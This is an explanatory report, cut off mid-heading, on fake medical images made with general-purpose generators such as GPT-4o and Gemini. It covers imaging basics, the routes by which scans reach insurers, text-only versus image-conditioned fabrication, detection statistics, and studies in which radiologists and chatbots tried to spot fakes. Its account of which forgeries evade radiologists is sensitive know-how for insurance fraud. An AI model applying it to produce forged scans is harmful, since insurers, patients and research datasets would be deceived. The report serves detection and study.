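# Fabricated medical images from general-purpose image generators: fraud, safety and detection

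## Kinds of fabricated medical image and how they are made

A fabricated medical image is a generated or altered picture that someone presents as a true record of a patient's body. An artificial X-ray deceives nobody in a textbook with a caption that gives its origin, but it is forged evidence when attached to an injury claim. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a medical illustration and an image passed off as a real patient's record.

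Forged scans predate artificial intelligence. A claimant could always hand in someone else's X-ray, but making a new one that would fool a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, used to take skill with image software or a purpose-built model. General-purpose image generators, which can make or edit pictures of any kind and which companies offer to the public or to developers, have removed most of that difficulty. The ones in ChatGPT and Gemini can now produce an X-ray from a plain description, and radiologists often mistake the result for a real one.

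### What a scan records

An X-ray is a single flat greyscale image made by passing a small amount of radiation through the body. Different tissues absorb different amounts of the radiation. Bone absorbs the most and appears white, fat and other soft tissues appear grey, and the air in the lungs appears black, according to MedlinePlus, a US government site for patients.

A CT (computed tomography) scanner also uses X-rays, but its source circles the patient, and a computer builds a cross-section of the body, called a slice, from each full turn. The bed then moves forward a little and the scanner takes the next slice. *Computed Tomography* (2022), a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), gives the usual slice thickness as 1 to 10 millimetres. Software can stack the slices into a three-dimensional picture.

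MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) uses a strong magnet and radio waves instead of X-rays. The magnet lines up the protons in the body's water, a pulse of radio waves knocks them out of line, and sensors detect the energy they release as they realign. The timing and amount of energy vary with the tissue. That is why MRI shows the brain, ligaments and other soft tissues more clearly than X-rays do, according to NIBIB's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI)*.

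A forger needs only a single picture to fake a chest X-ray, which is what an image generator makes, but faking a CT scan requires a long series of pictures, each consistent with its neighbours.

### From the scanner to the insurer

*Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a security guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the normal route of a scan. The hospital registers the patient, a doctor orders the scan, staff schedule it, and the machine makes the image. A technologist checks the image, may add notes, and sends it to the PACS, the hospital system that stores scans and passes them to the doctors who read them. A radiologist opens the image at a viewing workstation, interprets it, and sends the findings back to the PACS.

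The scan travels this route as a DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) file. DICOM is both a file format and a protocol that scanners, archives and workstations use to exchange images. According to the organisation behind it, almost every radiology device uses the standard. A DICOM file holds the pixels together with data about the patient and the examination. The scanner can fetch many of these details from the hospital's list of scheduled scans. Inside the hospital, an image therefore arrives with the patient's name, the order, the machine and the time.

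Patients can take their scans out of this system. *Understanding Patient Experiences, Opinions, and Actions Taken After Viewing Their Own Radiology Images Online* describes an American health system that lets patients open their X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans through an online portal as soon as the images reach the archive, before any doctor has reviewed them. In *Patient Attitudes About Viewing Their Radiology Images Online*, patients complained about the older method, which required them to visit the radiology file room, ask for a CD, and carry it to a recipient who might not own a CD drive.

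On this last leg, the scan is often converted from a DICOM file to a screenshot, printout or JPG, which keeps the picture and loses nearly everything else. Such conversion is ordinary. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) exported hundreds of real X-rays from their hospital's PACS as JPGs for an experiment in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. An insurer who receives such a copy can judge whether it looks like an X-ray, but has to ask the hospital whether it is the claimant's. A DICOM file would help somewhat, but software can rewrite its data fields unless a digital signature protects them.

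### Three kinds of fabrication

Fabricated images differ in how much of the picture is real. In text-only generation, none of it is real, because the generator makes the whole image from a typed description. The model has to produce the ribs, the heart, the grain of the image and the disease all at once, and it can get any of them wrong. Wang and colleagues list the typical faults as implausible anatomy, texture that is too smooth, and greys that do not match.

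Image-conditioned generation starts from a real image. The user supplies an image, such as a normal chest X-ray, and a description of a disease, and the generator returns a version that shows the disease and largely preserves the rest. Wang and colleagues compare this to editing. The model has much less to generate because the patient's anatomy and the background texture carry over. A person could in principle turn their own healthy chest X-ray into evidence of illness, and the anatomy would still roughly match theirs.

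Tampering means changing part of a real scan, for example by adding or removing a tumour. It matters most inside a hospital, where an intruder can alter a scan in the archive or on its way to the radiologist. The altered scan still has the right patient name, order and machine details, so the radiologist has no particular reason to doubt it. Cawthra and colleagues list unauthorised alteration of data as a threat to a PACS, and warn that clinicians may miss the change and misread the image.

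The techniques overlap, since adding a tumour to a CT scan and adding pneumonia to a chest X-ray are similar tasks for a model. The big practical difference is that someone who tampers with scans in a hospital needs access to its network, while someone making a false claim needs only a picture and somewhere to send it.

### How image generators work

Three families of model are used in this field. The oldest is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing neural networks. One generates images, and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. The second network's output is used to train the first. GANs can produce sharp images, but training them is unstable, and their images tend to lack some of the variety in the training data.

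Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the developers take a real picture and mix it with random static:

noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when *a* is close to 1 and almost entirely noise when *a* is close to 0. During training, the network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and learns to estimate the noise. After a very large number of examples, it can do this for pictures that were not in its training data. To make a new image, the software starts with pure static, has the network estimate the noise, removes a portion of it, and repeats. Broad shapes emerge in the early steps and fine texture in the later ones. The network also receives a numerical encoding of the caption, both in training and in use, so the words influence its noise estimates and therefore the image. Many systems run this process on a compressed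 version of the image and expand it at the end. To edit an existing picture, the software can start from a partly noised copy or give the network the picture as an additional input, and both methods preserve much of the original structure.

Autoregressive models build an image in the way a language model builds a sentence. A separate network first learns to turn pictures into sequences of tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary that each stand for a piece of visual content. The main model then learns to predict the next token from the text and from all the tokens so far. For an image of *n* tokens,

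p(image | text) = p(t₁ | text) × p(t₂ | t₁, text) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, text)

The software picks tokens one at a time according to these probabilities, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The same process can edit an existing picture if that picture's tokens are placed at the start of the sequence. The design is also easy to build into a multimodal model, which is a language model that can take images as input.

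It is often hard to tell which of these methods produced a given fake. OpenAI described the image generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, but developers can combine the two approaches. Wang and colleagues also point out that companies do not fully disclose the architectures or training data of their commercial models, and that they update the models frequently. Whichever method it uses, the model produces a picture that resembles the X-rays in its training data, without scanning a patient. A convincing resemblance does not show that the disease in the picture is medically correct.

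Medical image generators use the same methods as general-purpose ones, but their developers train or fine-tune them on scans, often together with the radiologists' reports. The best known here is RoentGen, which makes chest X-rays that radiologists have judged alongside images from ChatGPT. *A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation* lists others for three-dimensional lung CT and for MRI, most of them diffusion models. Researchers build these systems for legitimate reasons, chiefly to get more training data for rare conditions. Building one requires large collections of medical images, a lot of computing and a specialised training process, none of which a person needs in order to use a general-purpose generator.

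At first, these convenient tools produced poor results. In *What Does DALL-E 2 Know About Radiology?*, Adams, Busch and colleagues (2023) tested DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that OpenAI had introduced in April 2022. They requested X-rays of eight parts of the body and kept all four images that the model returned for each. The style and proportions looked right, but the details were wrong. Knees lacked the fibula, small bones of the wrist and foot merged, joints were fused, and every image of a hand cut off the fingertips. Requests for CT and MRI often produced something like a photograph of a whole sheet of film. Requests for fractures mostly produced distortions, and the model's content filter blocked words such as "bleeding", which ruled out tests of most other diseases. Adams and colleagues suspected that the training data held few diseased scans, since these are usually kept on restricted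 professional sites or in formats such as DICOM.

DALL-E 2 did better in one of their experiments, in which they erased parts of real X-rays and had it fill the gaps. For the pelvis, chest and upper spine, the results were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, so working from a real image was already easier than generating a whole one.

By 2026, image generators had largely overcome their earlier difficulty in depicting disease, at least in chest X-rays. Wang and colleagues prompted OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview with findings from real radiology reports, covering enlarged hearts, collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia. Four radiologists failed to recognise many of the resulting images as artificial.

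### Three harms

The most obvious use of a fabricated image is a false claim for money. Wang and colleagues mention insurance fraud and disability certification, but their experiment did not study fraud. The victim is usually an insurer, employer or public office, and the person who checks the image may have no medical training.

If a fabricated scan shows a tumour that does not exist, or hides one that does, a patient may get treatment they do not need or miss treatment they do. This possibility deserves attention, but Baydili and colleagues found that the evidence on such dangers comes mainly from controlled evaluations and does not demonstrate harm to patients in routine care.

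The remaining harm is to research, because even without fraud, unlabelled artificial images can end up in the large collections of scans that scientists use to train and test diagnostic software. Wang and colleagues warn that these collections could then contain unrealistic patterns of disease, that software could learn a generator's quirks, and that test scores could overstate the software's performance. Labelled artificial images, by contrast, may improve the software.

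### How to measure detection

A radiologist or computer program that sorts fabricated images from real ones can miss a fake or mistake a real image for a fake. Medical statistics has standard measures for both errors. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains them for tests of disease, and they apply directly to fabricated images if "fabricated" replaces "diseased".

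Sensitivity is the share of fabricated images that a reader or detector correctly flags, and specificity is the share of real images that it correctly accepts. The false-alarm rate is the share of real images wrongly flagged, or one minus specificity. Studies also report accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, but this depends on the proportion of real images in the set. If 90% of the images are real, a reader who accepts every image is 90% accurate without detecting any fabrications. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids this problem.

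Most automated detectors give each image a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an image is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more real images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random fabricated image as more suspicious than a random real one. An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and 1 is the best possible value (Altuncu, Franqueira and Li, 2024, *Deepfake*). A high AUROC does not show whether a particular threshold gives a tolerable number of false alarms.

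None of these measures answers the question an insurer would actually ask, which is how likely a flagged image is to be a fake. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all the images under examination that are fabricated:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The second term in the denominator represents false alarms. When fakes are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as broadly stable properties of a test, while predictive values change with prevalence. That stability is doubtful for fabricated images, because sensitivity measured on one generator may not hold for its next version. Test sets also usually contain a much higher proportion of fakes than a hospital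 or insurer would expect to see, so a flag that was nearly always right in the laboratory could be wrong most of the time in a claims office.

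## Radiologists tested on X-rays made by ChatGPT

Much of the alarm about fabricated X-rays stems from one experiment. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and colleagues published it in March 2026 as *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A "deepfake" is a realistic picture or recording that someone made or altered with AI. Radiologists had already struggled with images from specialised generators, but the fakes in this experiment came from ChatGPT, which anyone can use.

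### The experiment

Seventeen radiologists took part between April and August 2025. They worked at 12 centres in the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates, according to RSNA's press release, *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026). Some were still in training, and others had up to 40 years of experience. The main image set had 154 X-rays of the chest, spine and limbs. Half were real, and the other 77 came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then available in ChatGPT.

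In the first phase, the radiologists did not know what the experiment was about. They rated the technical quality of each image and gave a diagnosis, and the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. In the second phase, the researchers told them that some of the X-rays were artificial. The radiologists went through the same 154 images in random order, labeled each one real or generated, and rated their confidence in each answer.

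The third phase used 110 new chest images, 55 of them real and 55 generated by RoentGen, a model that Stanford researchers developed to make chest X-rays. This let Tordjman and colleagues compare a general-purpose tool with a specialised one. RSNA describes RoentGen as open-source, but *The Real Deal on Synthetic Images* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that researchers must sign a data agreement and take a course in handling biomedical data to get the trained model. The Stanford group has shared it with more than 300 researchers. Christian Bluethgen, a member of the group, told Zimmer that such models can cost more than $100,000 to build from scratch.

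### What the radiologists noticed

In the first phase, seven of the 17 radiologists reported that the set contained generated images. The widely repeated figure of 41% is therefore the share of radiologists who noticed fakes, not the share of fakes they caught. A radiologist who suspected a handful of images counted as having noticed, even if dozens of others had seemed genuine. The figure is also rough, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 64%.

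Even so, 41% is probably higher than the rate in ordinary work. These radiologists saw 77 fakes in one sitting, so they had many chances to notice any pattern the generator repeated, and the researchers then asked them directly about anything odd. A doctor who sees a single fabricated X-ray in a normal week has neither the repetition nor the question to help.

Many participants had no reason to be suspicious. Blum reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% did not know tools such as ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. Publicity about the experiment has presumably made more radiologists aware of this since then, but perhaps not more of the insurance staff and lawyers who also handle X-rays.

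The warning helped, but not enough to make the radiologists reliable. Their average accuracy on the GPT-4o set was 75% (95% confidence interval, 68% to 81%), according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Half of the images were real, so guessing would have scored 50%, and these accuracies are also balanced accuracies. They do not show whether the radiologists more often missed fakes or flagged real images as fake.

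On the RoentGen set the average was 70%, with an interval of 62% to 78%. The difference between the two sets was not statistically significant (P = .07), so the experiment does not establish whether one generator's images are harder for radiologists to recognise than the other's. The GPT-4o set included hands, legs and spines, while the RoentGen set was all chests, and the radiologists had already practised on 154 images before seeing RoentGen's. If the practice helped them, RoentGen's images were more convincing than the comparison suggests.

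Specialised generators had reached this level some time before. *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* describes a test of five hospital radiologists, each with at least five years of experience, on chest X-rays from a GAN. Their accuracy was 66.2%, and their sensitivity to the generated images was not significantly better than guessing. The new finding in 2026 was mainly that a consumer product, built for pictures of any kind, now produces X-rays that mislead radiologists about as often.

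According to RSNA's press release, individual radiologists' accuracy on the GPT-4o images ranged from 58%, little better than chance, to 92%. The release also says that accuracy on the RoentGen images "ranged from 62% to 78%", but the abstract gives those numbers as the confidence interval for the average, so individual scores probably varied more.

Years of experience did not explain which radiologists did well, and familiarity with AI did not help either. Dennstädt, in *Radiologists & AI often fail to detect manipulated X-ray images*, suggests that recognising a fake is a separate skill that radiologists do not learn from clinical work. This is plausible, since they are trained to tell disease from health, and until recently almost every image they saw had come from a patient.

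Musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones, joints and muscles, were significantly more accurate than the others. Many of the GPT-4o images showed limbs and spines, and several of the generator's faults were in the bones, so these doctors were judging material they knew unusually well. The size of their advantage is uncertain because, with only 17 participants in the study, any one subspecialty must have been a small group. The radiologists as a whole were about as confident in their answers on fakes as on real images, so their confidence did not indicate whether an image was fake.

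### Correct diagnoses of patients who do not exist

The first-phase diagnoses are in some ways more troubling than the detection scores. Radiologists were about 92% accurate in diagnosing both real and generated images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a news item in the urgent care medicine journal JUCM.

A generated X-ray has no patient, so no operation or follow-up scan can confirm a diagnosis. A "correct" answer presumably means the condition the researchers asked the generator to depict. The radiologists did not disagree with the intended diagnosis much more often than they did on real images, so GPT-4o's images conveyed the intended finding about as clearly as real ones. Disagreement would have been much more common if the images had the general look of an X-ray but showed a muddled fracture or a meaningless shadow.

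This matters for fraud because an insurer who doubts an injury will often ask a second doctor to read the X-ray. Although that check works against a claimant who exaggerates a real image, it fails if the image is fabricated and the second doctor confirms the fracture without considering whether the picture came from a scanner.

The 92% figure measures agreement on the main finding, which doesn't show that the rest of the anatomy is right. A generator that drew only obvious, textbook cases would also get high agreement. The pattern is not specific to ChatGPT. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, three radiologists looked at 100 real and 100 synthetic X-rays of the lower shin, some with a fracture that strongly suggests child abuse. The synthetic ones came from a diffusion model built to supply training data for software that detects the fracture.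 The radiologists diagnosed the fracture with 92% accuracy but were poor at separating real images from synthetic ones. This was a success for the developers, since training images are useful only if they show the disease properly, but the same quality makes an image useful to someone who wants to fake an injury.

### Asking chatbots to find the fakes

Tordjman and colleagues also gave the images to four multimodal models and asked each whether the X-ray was AI-generated or authentic. On the GPT-4o set, the abstract gives these results:

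| Reader | Accuracy on the GPT-4o set |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 83% |
| 17 radiologists, average | 75% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 56% |

The press release gives the lowest score as 57% instead of 56%. This looks like a rounding difference, since *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* (Hall, 2026) gives the unrounded figure as 56.5%. A score that low on 154 images is statistically consistent with guessing.

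Both OpenAI models beat the average radiologist, though not the best one. GPT-4o may be better at detecting images it made. Hall reports that its accuracy fell from 85.1% on its own images to 75.5% on RoentGen's. GPT-5 comes from the same company and may share some of whatever gave GPT-4o its advantage. But the experiment was not designed to explain the gap, and the RoentGen set also differed in the parts of the body it showed. GPT-4o still missed some of its own images, and none of the four models caught every fake in either set.

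RSNA reports that the four models scored between 52% and 89% on the RoentGen images, but does not name the best or the worst. That range deserves some caution, because RSNA mislabels the radiologists' confidence interval in the same sentence of its press release.

A claims handler might well paste a suspicious X-ray into a chatbot and ask whether it is real. Judging by these results, the value of the answer depends heavily on which chatbot they ask and perhaps on which generator made the image, something the handler does not know. The chatbots tested were general-purpose models, so their scores are little guide to how well detectors trained specifically for the task perform.

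### Visual signs and how long they may last

A few years earlier, Adams and colleagues had used DALL-E 2 to generate images of knees without a fibula and hands without fingertips, errors that a medical student could have caught. Tordjman and colleagues list much subtler faults in GPT-4o's images. Most are features that look too regular, and Tordjman said in the press release that "deepfake medical images often look too perfect."

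The bones in GPT-4o's X-rays are too smooth. On a real X-ray, the cortex, the dense outer layer of a bone, varies in thickness and has small irregularities, but GPT-4o tended to draw it evenly. The left and right sides of the body match too closely, spines are too straight, and the pattern of blood vessels in the lungs is too uniform. Soft tissue has a slightly unnatural texture. Dennstädt adds that images of the hand may lack fine details such as the shadows of the nail beds.

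Generated fractures are also too tidy. The break is often a smooth line that crosses the cortex on only one side of the bone, whereas a break through the whole bone would interrupt both sides.

Grain is perhaps the most interesting sign because it has a physical cause. X-ray images are grainy partly because radiation reaches the detector in random amounts. This random variation is relatively stronger behind dense parts of the body, where less radiation gets through, so the grain in a real image varies from place to place. A generator that has learned only what X-rays look like may produce similar grain across the whole image.

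The radiologists cited each of these signs in fewer than half of cases. Hall reports figures of 47% for smooth bones with an even cortex, 35% for uniform grain and 30% for unnatural soft tissue. Some of the signs also occur in real patients. Children's bones often break on one side only, and muscle spasm can straighten an injured neck, so treating every straight spine as a sign of forgery would lead to false accusations against some honest people. Murphy reports in *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* that Tordjman and colleagues warned that the visual signs may not be enough.

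The signs may not last, either, because they are faults of the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025, and the company has since released newer generators. Hall notes that Tordjman and colleagues expected updates to remove some of the faults. In Zimmer's July 2026 article, Tordjman still named symmetry, very even soft tissue and smooth bone contours as telltale signs as of late spring. That is some evidence that the signs outlasted the model used in the experiment, but it is one researcher's impression, not a new measurement. Wang and colleagues also found overly smooth texture in images from newer OpenAI and Google models, but their radiologists still missed many of the fakes.

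The change since DALL-E 2 suggests that the list of visible faults will keep shrinking. Missing bones were the first fault to disappear. The remaining faults are mostly in texture, which takes more attention to see and which a screenshot or compressed copy can blur. This also limits how much training can help. Tordjman and colleagues have published a set of their images with quizzes so that doctors can practise, but their experiment did not test whether practice improves accuracy, and doctors who train on GPT-4o's images learn to spot faults that other generators may not share.

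### CT, MRI and ultrasound

Tordjman called three-dimensional CT and MRI images the "logical next step" for generators. A second experiment from 2026 partly shows how radiologists cope with such scans. Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh published it in the journal *Clinical Radiology* in July. It included 182 radiologists, far more than the study by Tordjman and colleagues, but used far fewer images. Each radiologist completed an online survey with 20 generated images and 10 real ones.

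Cronshaw and Williams used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that anyone can download. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* explains that they fine-tuned an older version on small sets of reference scans, nearly all of which showed normal anatomy. Their experiment therefore tests whether a generated image can pass as a scan, but hardly tests whether a generator can depict disease.

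The radiologists correctly identified 75.0% of the generated images and 83.4% of the real ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 75.0% is a sensitivity, so it is not directly comparable to the 75% overall accuracy in the ChatGPT experiment.

Radiologists classified 91% of X-rays and 88% of ultrasound images correctly, compared with 77% of MRI and 70% of CT images. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* lists the eight most convincing fakes, six of which were CT images. Only 24% of the radiologists recognised the most convincing one, a head CT, as artificial. The next two were also head CTs, recognised by 43% and 59%.

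It is unclear how reliable the ranking is. AuntMinnie reports that the differences between types of scan were not statistically significant but gives a p-value of 0.015, which is below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. One of these statements may be a mistake, or the researchers may have used a stricter threshold. A more basic problem is that there were only 30 images across four types of scan, so two or three unusually good head CTs could account for much of the gap, however many people looked at them.

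Radiologists classified 91% of the X-rays correctly here but averaged only 75% on GPT-4o's, so it would also be wrong to infer from the first result that X-rays are safe. The participants and images differed, but the most likely explanation is that an old model with a little extra training makes worse X-rays than GPT-4o does.

The CT result has its own limitation because each survey image was a single slice, whereas radiologists normally scroll through a full stack of matching slices. A convincing single slice is enough to deceive someone who accepts a screenshot, but neither experiment tested whether a general-purpose generator can make a convincing stack.

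In the Edinburgh results, as in the smaller experiment, years of experience and familiarity with AI made no difference. Radiologists whose specialist interest matched the image did slightly better, at 80.7% against 76.9%. With 182 participants, this is firmer evidence than the result for musculoskeletal radiologists, and it suggests that specialists have a real but small advantage.

### From the test to real use

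Neither experiment measured how often radiologists would detect a fake in practice. The researchers chose the test images, and in Tordjman's experiment they matched generated and real X-rays by body part, so the results do not show what share of a generator's output could deceive a radiologist. This limitation matters less for fraud, because a forger would also discard the bad attempts and submit the best one.

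The even mix of real and generated X-rays is a more serious difference from practice. If an insurer received 10,000 X-rays and 100 were fabricated, a proportion chosen only for illustration, a reader with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% would flag 75 fakes and 2,475 genuine images. Only about 3% of the flags would be right. Even at 92%, the score of the best radiologist in the ChatGPT experiment, about nine flags in ten would be wrong. In practice, though, a reader who expects fakes to be rare will flag fewer images, making fewer false accusations but missing more forgeries.

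The radiologists also judged the images outside the clinical software they normally use. In a hospital they would have the patient's name, the reason for the examination and often earlier scans. A generated chest X-ray might look real but not match the ribs in the patient's earlier scans. The experiments therefore probably understate how well a hospital could catch a fake that arrived from outside. The test conditions were closer to those of an insurer who has a JPG and nothing to compare it with.

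Tordjman warned that fabricated fractures could be used in lawsuits and that hackers might insert artificial images into hospital records. In an editorial alongside the study, *The Democratization of Deceit*, Rajesh Bhayana and Satheesh Krishna of the University of Toronto argued that looking at an image may no longer be enough to establish that it is authentic, though they did not present this as a case against AI. They concluded, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, that the aim must be to ensure that "trust is built into the system itself", so that establishing authenticity no longer depends on a doctor's eye.

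John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks the fear is overdone. He told Zimmer that hospitals control medical images tightly from the scanner to the radiologist's screen, and that no outsider has the authority to insert one. He said an intruder with enough access to do so could cause more damage by easier means, such as altering the written reports. Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic broadly agreed but accepted that such an attack is possible.

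Mongan's argument is a reasonable answer to the warning about hackers, but a hospital's controls do not apply to a picture that a claimant sends straight to an insurer. The editorial's point holds in that case, and the insurer's best course is to get the scan from the hospital that supposedly made it.

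## Real X-rays edited to show a disease

Someone who wants to fake an illness can describe it to an image generator, or give the generator a real X-ray, perhaps their own, and ask it to add the disease. In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that forgers often alter authentic scans instead of generating them from scratch, though they support this with citations rather than a count of cases.

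The most direct test of the two methods is a study by Wang and colleagues, published in *Frontiers in Medicine* in July 2026. Radiologists in the study flagged more than half of the X-rays that two recent generators made from text, but only about a third of those the same generators made from a real X-ray.

### Four radiologists and 1,600 X-rays

Wang and colleagues took 320 chest X-rays of sick patients from their hospital's archive, 80 for each of four conditions. These were cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), pneumothorax (a collapsed lung, with air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and pneumonia. For each patient, they also found a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and ten-year age group.

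The researchers put each sick patient's age, sex and radiology report findings into a standard request. They sent it to both gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, once on its own and once with the matched normal X-ray attached. This produced four images per patient, or 1,280 in all. Each generated image had a real counterpart, the sick patient's own X-ray.

Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience then viewed the 1,280 generated images and the 320 real images of disease in random order, and judged whether each was real or synthetic. They knew the patient's age and sex, the disease, and one specific finding, such as how far a lung had collapsed, but not how many images were synthetic.

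### Detection rates

The table gives the share of generated images that the radiologists flagged as synthetic.

| Generator | Text-only | Image-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |
| Both together | 56.1% | 34.0% |

The radiologists also wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays, so some of their correct flags were presumably lucky guesses. They flagged image-conditioned fakes less often than text-only fakes with both generators and for all four diseases. In a statistical model that accounted for generator, disease, age, sex, and differences among readers and cases, the odds that a radiologist would flag an image-conditioned fake were about a quarter of the odds for a text-only one.

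Over the whole experiment, sensitivity was 45.0% and specificity 92.4%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 68.7%. Tordjman's radiologists averaged 75% on GPT-4o's images, but the participants, body parts and instructions all differed, so the lower figure does not prove that the newer generators are better. In a smaller test from November 2026, one clinician separated real chest X-rays from ones made by Nano Banana, a Google image generator, with 76% accuracy, according to Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*

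Google's images were easier to catch than OpenAI's under both methods. Radiologists flagged 55.2% of the fakes meant to show pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), against 39.1% for pneumonia, 41.3% for cardiomegaly and 44.5% for pleural effusion. A collapsed lung often appears as a very fine line at the lung's edge, with no lung markings beyond it, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this is hard for the generators to draw convincingly. The radiologists also flagged fakes of men somewhat less often than fakes of women, a difference that Wang and colleagues do not explain.

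The radiologists disagreed a great deal, which the averages don't show. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several readers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.31 for text-only images and 0.13 for image-conditioned ones. If the edited X-rays had contained an obvious flaw, the radiologists would have tended to flag the same images.

Individual radiologists also differed in how readily they flagged X-rays as fake. Wang and colleagues report how many fakes each radiologist missed, and the numbers flagged here are calculated from those counts. Of the 320 X-rays that gpt-image-2 made from a real one, the radiologist with 13 years of experience flagged 146, or 46%. The one with four years flagged 15, or 5%. The group as a whole flagged real X-rays more often than that, so this radiologist's flags may have carried almost no information about these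 images. Excluding this radiologist would raise the 30.2% in the table to 39%. The advantage of editing does not depend on any one radiologist, but the exact rates clearly vary with who reads the X-rays.

### Why a real X-ray helps

Most of what a radiologist judges in an X-ray is ordinary anatomy and grain. A generator can keep these when it edits a normal X-ray, but has to create them when it works from text.

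Wang and colleagues used three standard measures of how closely the generators' images matched the real ones. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images region by region, and equals 1 if they are identical. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images, and is lower when they look more alike. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the averages and spreads of such features across two sets of images, and is lower when the sets are more alike.

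The first comparison was between each edited X-ray and the normal one it started from. OpenAI's model stayed closer to the original, with an average SSIM of 0.68 against 0.61 for Google's and an LPIPS of 0.23 against 0.43. Neither SSIM is close to 1, so the generators apparently redrew the whole image to resemble the original rather than just adding a disease to it.

Starting from a real X-ray reduced the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the generated images and the real diseased ones from 118 to 53 for OpenAI's model and from 144 to 105 for Google's. A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike. Two random halves of the real set had an FID of about 43 from each other. Comparing this with the 53 for OpenAI's model understates how much its edited images differ from real X-rays, because FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, and each half had only 160 images, while each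 generated set had 320.

A generator could score well on similarity to the source by barely changing the normal X-ray. Its SSIM and LPIPS would be excellent, and radiologists would rarely flag the result because it would be nearly a real image, but the image would be useless as evidence of illness. The radiologists were given the supposed finding, so a complete absence of disease might have made them suspicious. However, Wang and colleagues state clearly that they did not check whether the images showed the right disease, in the right place and to the right degree.

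### Does the edited X-ray show the disease?

Other researchers have checked this on different images. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that uses RoentGen, the specialised chest X-ray model, to add diseases to real X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 edited images without knowing what the tool had been asked to add. They judged 93% realistic. For six conditions, including cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and pneumonia, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of the images. The tool did worse with emphysema (76%) and small lung nodules (70%).

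It also added things that nobody requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images that were supposed to show fluid in the lungs, which is medically reasonable since heart failure often causes both. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other condition. An edited X-ray can therefore look real and show the requested disease but still misrepresent the rest of the patient's condition.

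RoentGen was trained on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, so its success does not show that a general-purpose generator would do as well. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on *MedForge*, provide the best evidence on general-purpose generators in *Med-Banana*. In a version of the paper they have since revised, they gave several image editors healthy chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, with a one-line instruction to add a disease. Two trained medical annotators scored the results from 0 to 10. For the medical plausibility of the disease, GPT-Image-2 averaged 6.5, Google's Nano-Banana-2 averaged 6.4 and the original Nano-Banana averaged 4.4.

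A score of 6.5 is hard to interpret on its own. When Chen and colleagues had two AI models score GPT-Image-2's edits on the same question, one gave an average of 7.4 and the other, a model adapted for medicine, gave 3.8. Comparisons between editors and between types of scan are more informative. The annotators scored the newer Google editor well above the older one. They also scored chest X-rays higher than brain MRI, with averages of 6.4 and 4.8 across all editors and criteria.

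Pneumothorax was among the diseases with the highest scores here, although it was the one that Wang's radiologists flagged most. Both results can be right, because an edit may depict a collapsed lung well enough for an annotator who is checking for one and still leave a line or a patch of texture that looks artificial to a radiologist.

### Side by side with a real X-ray

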